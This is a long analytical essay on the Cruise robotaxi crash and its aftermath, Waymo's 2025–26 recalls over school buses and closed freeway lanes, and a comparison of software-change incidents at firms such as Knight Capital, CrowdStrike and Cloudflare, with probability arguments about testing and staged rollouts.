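The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's summary, one of the DMV's stated reasons was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at the 3 October meeting. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The delay mattered for safety because the rest of the fleet had the same software. Cruise kept running driverless cars elsewhere until 26 October, more than three weeks after the crash.

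### The recall, the penalties and the end of the robotaxis

In November, Cruise recalled the part of its software that detects collisions. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary. NHTSA (2023) described the defect similarly when it acknowledged the recall. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) put the number of affected systems at 950 and the share with the defect at 100%.

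Cruise wrote a software update and installed it on test cars with human supervisors, according to its statement in Autonomous Vehicle International. The recall dealt only with what a car did after a collision, but NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It opened that investigation after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and it had found two other public reports of cars moving too close to people in crosswalks.

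Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive and co-founder, resigned after the crash. Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

In 2024, Cruise agreed to penalties over its reporting of the crash. It agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal with the Justice Department over a false report to NHTSA. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits almost certainly cost Cruise far more.

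Cruise resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), a filing for a later recall. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and use Cruise's technology for driver assistance in its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition. The crash, which had kept Cruise out of commercial service for more than a year, was only one reason for the decision.

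Uber had left the field earlier. It told the NTSB in 2019 that its new safety management system would take four to five years to complete, but it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, before the system was due to be finished.

### Why more miles would probably have missed Cruise's flaw

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If such events happen at random, once every $m$ miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one in $M$ miles is

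$$P = 1 - e^{-M/m}$$

Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by October 2023. If $m$ is 10 million, the chance of encountering the problem in that distance is about 39%. If $m$ is 100 million, it is about 5%. For a 95% chance, Cruise would have needed to drive roughly 30 million miles in the first case and 300 million in the second. Encountering the problem would also have meant injuring somebody.

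Cruise made the estimate after the crash, and the wide range shows how uncertain the estimate was. Even so, it is a good reason not to rely on road miles to test how cars handle rare events. Engineers have to create such events in simulation or on a closed course.

Engineers at Cruise could have placed a dummy under a stopped car and checked whether the software would move the car. The NTSB had reported in 2019 that the Tempe collision pushed Herzberg under Uber's car, which carried her along, so a list of hazards from earlier self-driving crashes could have included a person trapped beneath the vehicle.

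Fault injection, a second kind of test, means deliberately giving one part of a system wrong information to see what the rest does. Engineers could have simulated a frontal collision with a pedestrian while feeding the software data that indicated a side impact. If the simulated car then drove off, they would have learned that a single wrong classification could make a car drag a pedestrian instead of staying stopped. They could have tested the map in the same way, or compared its lane edges with the actual street.

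These tests are easier to think of after the crash than before it. No company can try every combination of a wrong position, a wrong map and an unusual collision. It is more manageable to test a general rule, such as that after contact with anything other than a vehicle, the car must not move until the software has accounted for the object it hit. Engineers can check that rule in thousands of simulated crashes without imagining each one separately.

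### When pulling over is the wrong default

Cruise had a sensible reason to make its cars pull over after some collisions. A car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Human drivers usually move to the side of the road after a minor collision for the same reason.

But the rule is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it. Suppose $q$ is the probability that somebody is, $H$ is the harm from moving the car in that case, and $B$ is the expected harm from leaving it in the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only when

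$$q\,H < B$$

If driving over a trapped person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane, then $q$ has to be below one in 1,000. A car that has just been scraped by another vehicle, with no pedestrian nearby, might meet that condition, but one that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her clearly doesn't.

Cruise's software had no adequate way to represent that doubt. It classified the collision as one type and carried out the matching response, though its information about the pedestrian's position was wrong. The designers had specified one response to side collisions and another to more serious ones, but apparently hadn't specified what the car should do when the software couldn't reliably distinguish between them.

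Staying still would have been the safer default in that situation, because a car can pull over later if the road is clear, whereas an injury from dragging is permanent. Arizona's 2018 rules for driverless cars gave a complete stop as an example of a reasonably safe state after a system failure. But stopping is wrong in some places, such as on a railway crossing or beside a fire, so a car would need exceptions, and each exception would bring back some of the risk.

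A person could make the decision in the remaining cases. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who received the first report of any accident. According to an employee's notes from interviews about a week later, one of them had seen the pedestrian land on the robotaxi's hood, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't confirm this, because one declined an interview and the other didn't respond. If the notes are accurate, requiring the car to wait for a human's approval would probably have prevented the dragging.

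## Waymo in 2025 and 2026, with school buses, closed freeway lanes and repeated software fixes

Uber's and Cruise's design flaws each became public through a single crash. At Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, the main problem has been recurring faults. Waymo filed at least five recalls of its driverless taxis between December 2025 and November 2026. Two of the faults, driving past stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes, recurred after the company had installed a fix.

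### What a recall means when the operator owns every car

Vehicles under a US recall can sometimes stay on the road. A recall begins when the manufacturer files a Part 573 report with NHTSA, which gives the number of vehicles, the safety defect, the events that led the company to act, and the remedy. With ordinary cars, the manufacturer then writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer.

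Waymo owns its whole fleet and installs software remotely, so it has no other owners to notify and can finish the repair before it files a recall. When it recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, all of them had been running the new software for more than three weeks.

The filing still puts the company's account of the defect on the public record, where NHTSA can compare it with later events. If reports suggest that the remedy didn't work, the agency can open a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall. If the final remedy isn't ready, the company can apply a temporary one, but it must then file an amended report with NHTSA describing the final version.

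Waymo describes its recalls as voluntary. NHTSA didn't order the one in December, but the head of its defects office had emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would stop driving at school times, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. The next day, NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions, with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

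| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | New software, installed 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slows but doesn't stop for flood water on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | New software, on all driverless cars by 29 June |
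| November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops new software |
| November 2026 | Moves off against a police officer's signal | 4,488 | New software, complete by 6 November |

### How a change in prediction sent cars past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. If a taxi was in a bus's way, the software would move the taxi. Moving is useful when a city bus needs to pull out, but wrong when a school bus has its stop arm extended and children may be crossing.

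The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a taxi waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

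| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release on most of its cars. |
| 22 September | A taxi slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts. This is the first event that Waymo later links to the fault. |
| 25 September | Waymo receives the first of 12 citations that it links to the fault. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such passes and find the cause. |
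| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages. The last of the 12 citations is for 14 November. |
| 2 December | The Safety Board reviews the fault, along with data on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decides on a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall. |

NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of a news report from Atlanta about an incident on 22 September. A taxi had stopped at a side street, then turned in front of a school bus and driven along its whole left side while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's first known event has the same date but a different description, so it may have involved another car.

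The fault came from a mismatched update, in which the new release changed predictions that an older feature relied on. A regression test with a stopped school bus could have caught the problem, but only if the simulation ran long enough after the taxi stopped to show it driving on.

A staged rollout was also poorly suited to finding the school bus fault. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or 18 million in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, and received twelve citations in that time, one for every 1.5 million miles. A first stage with 5% of the fleet would have driven about 100,000 miles a week and taken 15 weeks on average to produce one citation. CrowdStrike's bad file, by comparison, would have crashed test computers almost immediately. Waymo's own monitoring could find illegal passes that police and schools missed, as it did on 22 September, but even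 a rate several times higher would have been hard to notice in a small first stage.

### More violations in Austin

On 5 November, the day installation began, Waymo told the Austin Independent School District that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a taxi drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

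Those five passes are weak evidence against the fix, because the cars may still have had the old software. The district's 19 videos run only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo didn't finish installing the new version until 17 November.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. It had a good reason to install the fix gradually, since a rushed fix can introduce new faults, but the gradual rollout left cars with a known defect driving near schools for up to 12 days. Pausing during the hours the district requested would have removed that danger without rushing the fix.

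Waymo's taxis still passed stopped school buses after every affected car had received the fix. On 1 December, one drove past a bus that was loading students and had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Announcing its recall that week, Waymo nevertheless claimed that the update made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

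In early December the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total was 24.

The district counted about 1.5 passes a week before the fix and five in total over the two months to mid-January. If about three of those weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced around eight. A Poisson distribution with a mean of eight gives five or fewer about 19% of the time, so Austin's count doesn't establish that the fix reduced the rate.

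### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a taxi with nobody inside approached an Austin school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi was the first vehicle to stop, but it then passed the bus.

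Waymo's cars can request information or advice from a person watching remotely. The taxi sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Four human drivers also passed the bus that morning while the taxi was waiting, and another followed the taxi past it. The taxi's software had stopped correctly, but the human assistant's mistake let it drive on. In San Francisco, by contrast, requiring a person's approval might have kept Cruise's taxi from dragging a pedestrian. The human check must therefore be designed too, including what the assistant can see and what the car does with the answer.

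Suppose the car's software misses active signals in a fraction $m$ of encounters and a remote assistant gets them wrong in a fraction $w$. If either one can release the car, the chance of an illegal pass is roughly $m + w$. If the car may move only when both find the signals off, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is

$$P = m\,w$$

If each had an error rate of 1%, a number invented for illustration, the first arrangement would fail about once in 50 encounters and the second once in 10,000. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because glare or a bad camera angle could mislead both. Requiring agreement would also leave some taxis waiting unnecessarily behind parked buses, but those delays do much less harm than wrongly releasing a taxi near children.

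The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the agent answered incorrectly or how much the taxi's own sensors had detected. In December, almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance and the criteria that a car or a remote assistant uses to decide whether to pass a stopped bus.

### Did the fix fail, or was there a second cause?

At least one pass, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. The November fix gave waiting for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. In the January incident the taxi did wait, but then left because it had received a wrong answer.

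Other causes seem to have existed even before the fix. Austin counted 19 passes by 14 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations from all cities to the fault. Waymo may not have received every ticket when it filed, or it may have attributed some passes to something else. Austin's transportation director told School Transportation News that some taxis hadn't stopped at all, which doesn't fit well with a fault that made stopped or stopping cars set off again. The November software also contained "other enhancements" for school buses, so Waymo already knew of other things to improve.

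On this evidence, the fix may have corrected the fault that Waymo described and still left its cars unsafe around school buses. A student crossing the road faces the same danger whether the software or a remote assistant makes the mistake, but the two causes need different repairs, since better priorities in the software can't correct a remote assistant's mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026),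 a blog post on the agency's filing.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging because Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, which would probably have caught repeated passes there. But a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in Waymo's first known event, and the period includes the summer holidays.

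A majority after the fix doesn't by itself mean that the fix did nothing, because the later period was much longer. Suppose cars passed buses $a$ times per school week during the $w$ weeks before the fix and $b$ times per school week during the $W$ weeks after it. Most passes came later if

$$b\,W > a\,w \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{b}{a} > \frac{w}{W}$$

The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix. If later passes continued until the query opened, $W$ is about 35 school weeks, and the rate could have fallen by almost three-quarters. If they stopped in March, as Waymo's reply suggests, $W$ is about 15, and the rate until then must have stayed above 60% of its old level. Waymo's own defence therefore suggests that the November fix had a modest effect and later changes had a larger one. This inference is rough because the fleet was growing and NHTSA may have counted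 some passes from before September.

### Closed freeway lanes, in spring and again in autumn

The freeway recalls followed a similar course. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its fleet received information about closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

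In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes for its cars entering freeway construction zones in May. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A passenger on a May trip said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, and that police chased it.

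Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

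The entries resumed in the autumn, and Waymo recorded eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. It tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, but three more taxis entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

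California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The department cited the construction zones and a taxi that had tried to get around a police car slowing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that this taxi briefly used the shoulder before police closed the shoulder too.

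Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November. It was still working on a freeway remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recalls covered 4,488 cars, the entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

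The evidence that a fix fell short is stronger for the closed freeway lanes than for the school buses. Waymo said the June software would improve recognition of construction zones, but its cars later drove into zones marked with cones. They also entered construction zones at a similar rate before and after the update, 13 times in 38 days in spring and 11 times in 40 days in autumn. The fleet was about 16% larger by November, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether the risk per mile fell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries.

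### A forgotten hand signal and a flooded road

The other November recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a taxi to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the taxi's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the taxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Waymo concluded that its software hadn't reliably remembered the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her. The software should follow an instruction to stop until the officer gives a new one or it has good evidence that nobody is directing traffic any longer, and briefly losing sight of the officer is not enough.

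Waymo linked only this collision to the fault. It began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. The school bus fix had reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event.

Waymo responded to flooded roads by restricting its cars first and working on the software afterwards. On 20 April, an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo loses some trips because of such limits, but they work without engineers having to find out why the software drove the car into the water.

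### What the crash comparisons measure

Waymo defends its cars mainly with their overall crash record. In December 2025 it claimed 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also claimed a 92% reduction in crashes involving pedestrians. A spokesperson told The Independent that Waymo had 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, which is the same reduction ($1 - 1/12$ is about 92%).

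In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared its cars' crash rates per mile with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Using data from 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year, they found a large reduction in crashes, including 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's involvement is a reason for caution, but modest errors in the benchmarks wouldn't erase a difference this large.

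The study ended before the August 2025 release and before Waymo widely expanded its freeway service. It is good evidence that earlier software crashed less on the streets where the cars then drove, but little evidence of how later software behaves near school buses or in freeway construction zones. It also covers too few miles to compare deaths, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

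A comparison of crash rates would have missed the school bus fault, even if it had continued into the autumn, because Waymo reported no collisions from it. The lack of collisions doesn't show that the illegal passes were safe. If each pass has a probability $c$ of causing a collision, the chance of $n$ passes without one is $(1-c)^n$. For 24 passes, that chance is still 5% when $c$ is about 12%, so 24 passes without a collision can't rule out a one-in-ten risk on each pass.

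Waymo claims that its cars do better than human drivers around stopped school buses, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how often each encounters one. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often its cars do. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of that total, but its taxis may also make up a tiny share of the city's traffic.

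On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi drove cautiously enough for a school area at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A slower approach might have avoided the collision, even if a human driver would have hit the child harder.

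### Why one fault can affect every car

A fleet can crash less than human drivers overall and still have a serious weakness. The total crash rate is a sum over all the situations that a car meets:

$$R = \sum_s f_s\,p_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often situation $s$ occurs per million miles and $p_s$ is the chance of a crash in that situation. An automated system can lower $p_s$ in thousands of common situations because it is never drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. But if a new release sharply raises $p_s$ in one rare situation, $R$ hardly changes.

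Human mistakes are also spread out in a way that a fleet's are not. Suppose $N$ cars pass a closed lane and each enters it with probability $p$. If the drivers make their mistakes independently, the expected number of entries is $Np$ and the variance is $Np(1-p)$. If all the cars run the same software, and for any given closure there is a probability $p$ that it misleads every one of them, the expected number is still $Np$, but the variance is

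$$N^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is $N$ times as large. In an invented example with 1,000 cars and $p = 0.001$, human drivers would produce about one entry at each closure and very rarely more than five. The fleet would make no mistakes at most closures, but all 1,000 cars would enter at about one closure in 1,000. Real fleets are less extreme, because each car arrives at a different moment and in different traffic. But five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area entries in May happened on one day, as one would expect from a shared fault.

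Because Waymo's cars share software, one correct repair can fix the whole fleet quickly. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days. A ticket usually changes only the behaviour of the driver who receives it, and Austin's cameras have gradually reduced illegal passes of school buses from more than 10,000 a year, partly by discouraging repeat offenders. When Waymo's cars kept passing buses, an official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". The cars' behaviour could change only when Waymo sent them new software or instructions, so after an incomplete repair any car in the fleet could repeat the mistake.

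Waymo can also use its connection to the cars to limit the effects of a fault before engineers understand it. After one taxi enters a closed lane, the company could immediately bar the others from that stretch of road. It similarly restricted the fleet after the flood in April, on the same day. On 18 May, however, seven taxis entered construction lanes before Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day.

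## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the incidents began when a recent change combined with an older fault. The table below lists them by date and omits a few minor ones. "None known" means neither investigators nor the company reported one.

| Incident | What had recently changed | Latent fault | Warning missed | Did an independent stop exist and work? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
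| Bellingham pipeline, 1999 | Two new records in a live database | Gouged pipe; unreliable relief valve | 41 closures of the inlet valve | Existed, but the relief valve failed | Three deaths, eight injuries |
| Browns Ferry reactor, 2006 | None known | Pump controllers that failed under heavy network traffic | None known | Yes, operators scrammed the reactor | Shutdown |
| Hatch reactor, 2008 | Software on an office computer | Two-way link to a control system | The company had found the link but not removed it | Yes, automatic scram | 48-hour shutdown |
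| Bayer plant, 2008 | The whole control system | Weak heater, which led operators to bypass an interlock | Laboratory results showing too much methomyl | No, and operators had bypassed the ordinary interlock | Two deaths; eight people with symptoms |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Trading code on seven of eight servers | Unused function with a broken counter | 97 automatic emails | No | Over $460 million |
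| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | No relevant software change known | Software that discarded an object's past positions | Operators' phone use | Existed, but Uber's system switched off the Volvo's brakes | One death |
| Citigroup router, 2021 | Removal of some risk checks | Bug that disabled the duplicate check | None known | No; the exchange noticed | Over a million orders for one stock |
| Citigroup typing error, 2022 | No new software | No hard block on a basket's total value | 711 warnings in one pop-up | Partly; other controls held back most of the basket | $48 million |
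| Cruise, 2023 | None known | Pulling over after a wrongly classified collision | None known | No; a check for wheel faults happened to stop the car | Pedestrian dragged about 20 feet |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Detection rules | 21 fields but only 20 inputs | None known | No | 8.5 million crashed devices |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Predictions of other road users' intentions | Feature that moved taxis out of a bus's way | The school district's reports | None known | At least 24 illegal passes in Austin |
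| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | Program that halted on an oversized file | None known | No | About three hours of widespread errors |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A setting that turned off a testing tool | Kill switch that failed on one type of rule | The November outage | No | Errors on 28% of traffic for 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | New program for removing addresses | Empty request that returned every customer's addresses | None known | No; an engineer stopped the program | About 1,100 withdrawn address blocks |
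| Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026 | None known | Poor handling of construction zones | The spring entries, before those in autumn | None known | 24 known entries |
| Hatch reactor, 2026 | Replacement network switch | Missing protection against network loops | None known | Yes, automatic scram | Shutdown |

### Small changes and older faults

Eleven of the sixteen incidents followed a recent change, and most of those changes looked minor. The clear exception is Bayer, which replaced a whole control system. Someone adding two database records or updating an office computer had little reason to expect an accident, because the danger came from what the changed part was connected to.

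Data from British financial firms show a similar pattern, with most incidents starting from something the firms considered ordinary. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* analysed over a million changes made in 2019 and found that 3.8% of those classed as major caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Firms are therefore right to examine major changes more closely, but they made far fewer of them, so major changes accounted for only about 2,600 of 13,767 incidents, or less than a fifth.

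The older fault was often in a part of the system that nobody was working on. Knight had broken its counter seven years earlier, in code it no longer used, so testing only the new code wouldn't have found the fault. At Hatch in 2026, by contrast, the replacement switch introduced the wrong setting about 40 minutes before the shutdown.

Five incidents followed no known recent change to the system. The Tempe and Cruise crashes and Citigroup's typing error are the clearest exceptions to the pattern of mismatched updates. Their triggers came from outside the software: a woman crossing a road, another driver's collision and a number typed in the wrong box. All three could have happened even if the companies had stopped updating their software. Uber and Citigroup had, however, weakened their safeguards without changing any code. Uber cut its test crews from two people to one the autumn before the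 crash, and Citigroup loosened a price control two years before its error.

Only the three nuclear incidents had an independent stop that fully worked, and none of them caused a known injury. This supports having a separate protection system, but nuclear plants also have licensed operators, regular equipment tests and a regulator that inspects them, so the stop alone doesn't explain the lack of known injuries.

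The worst possible harm also depends on what a system controls. No fault in Knight's router could have started a fire. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, Olympic estimated at least $45 million in property damage at Bellingham. Citigroup's loss was similar, at $48 million, but three people also died at Bellingham, so financial loss is a poor way to compare the cases.

### Which safeguards would have worked

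The next table gives a judgement for each safeguard. "Stopped" means the safeguard would have prevented most of the harm, even if something still went wrong.

| Safeguard | Would probably have stopped | Would probably not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Second-person review | Knight | Bayer, Cloudflare in November |
| Version check | Knight, CrowdStrike | Tempe, Cruise, Citigroup's typing error |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike, Cloudflare in December | Knight, Waymo's school bus fault |
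| Rollback | None, though it shortened Cloudflare's November outage | Knight, CrowdStrike |
| Offline testing | CrowdStrike, Citigroup's router, Hatch in 2026 | Hatch in 2008, if engineers had tested the office computer alone |
| Interlock | Bayer, Cruise's dragging, Citigroup's typing error | Browns Ferry, CrowdStrike |
| Automatic limit | Knight, both Citigroup incidents | Tempe, CrowdStrike |

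A check by a second person is useful when the question is simple. At Knight, that person would only have had to compare eight servers. Bayer's reviewers faced a much broader question, whether a plant was ready to start, and they ticked "yes" for procedures that didn't cover the new controls. The FCA found that firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected nothing all year. This is a reason not to rely on approval alone, though it doesn't prove that the boards were useless, since staff may fix problems before a meeting or avoid submitting weak proposals.

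Version checks can be automatic and take little effort, but they detect only mismatches between parts. Every part of Cruise's system could have had the correct version number, and the car would still have pulled over.

Offline testing helps only if engineers run the right test. At Bellingham, engineers couldn't reproduce the slowdown even after the accident, so it is uncertain whether offline testing would have helped. The NTSB recommended both testing changes offline and having trained reviewers check the test methods and results before a change reaches the live system.

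Rollback can't undo a fire or a collision, and it can't easily reach a computer that keeps crashing.

Interlocks and limits don't require engineers to predict the fault. A limit on Knight's total position would have worked whether the cause was an old function, a typing mistake or a broken counter. But somebody has to choose the limit. If it is too low, it will stop legitimate work, and staff will then raise it or look for ways around it, as operators did at Bayer.

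In at least six of the incidents, the company already had a suitable safeguard but hadn't applied it where the fault was. Citigroup's New York desk had a block that London lacked. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released program code in stages but sent rules and settings everywhere at once. Uber's car had factory brakes that could respond to pedestrians. The SEC found that other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, but the router's team had none. Listing existing safeguards and the systems they didn't cover might have helped these companies more than inventing new ones.

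### What a staged rollout can reveal

Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 machine-hours, and that the hours are independent. As with Cruise's road miles, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in $T$ machine-hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-T/10{,}000}$$

If a company watches 50 machines for 24 hours, $T$ is 1,200 and the chance is about 11%. To reach 95%, it needs about 30,000 machine-hours, which means watching the same 50 machines for 25 days or 1,250 machines for one day.

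A first day without trouble is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe. With 95% confidence, it rules out only faults that occur more often than about once in 400 machine-hours. A fault that occurs about once in 10,000 machine-hours has an 89% chance of not appearing during the trial, but it will appear about once an hour if the company then updates 10,000 machines. The company needs to keep watching for faults after the full release and be ready to reverse it.

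Many faults also need a trigger. If the trigger occurs $r$ times per machine-hour and causes a failure with probability $c$, the chance of seeing a failure becomes

$$P = 1 - e^{-r\,c\,T}$$

When $r$ is zero, so is $P$, however long the trial lasts. No released rule examined CrowdStrike's 21st field before 19 July 2024. If a million computers used the new format for four months, they ran for about 2.9 billion machine-hours without any chance of revealing the fault. Knight's gradual installation didn't reveal its fault for the same reason. Waymo's rollout had some chance of revealing the school bus fault, because its taxis met stopped buses, but they rarely received a citation.

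Engineers can avoid a long wait by creating the trigger on purpose. If a test makes the trigger 1,000 times as frequent as in normal use, the 30,000 machine-hours shrink to 30. CrowdStrike did something similar after its outage by testing a specific value in every field. But engineers must first suspect what kind of trigger matters.

The independence assumption can also fail. If a fault appears only during a traffic surge that reaches every machine at once, 50 machines provide little more information than one. In the worst case, the 1,200 machine-hours count as only 24, and the chance of finding the fault falls from 11% to about 0.24%. A good first stage should therefore include machines with different workloads and last through at least one busy period.

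The FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had better results than those with longer release cycles. Small releases probably make faults easier to trace. But firms that released often also tended to have more automation and less old technology, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

### Perrow, high-reliability research and Leveson

Researchers disagree about why organisations keep having such accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the explanation in *Normal Accidents* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He rated systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part spreads rapidly to others. Perrow argued that a system with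 both properties will inevitably have some accidents, which he called "normal". *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that the two properties don't cause an accident by themselves. In most of the cases here, the trigger was an update.

Perrow also thought that extra safeguards could create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Similarly, the inlet valve at Bellingham protected the terminal by sending a pressure surge back into the pipeline.

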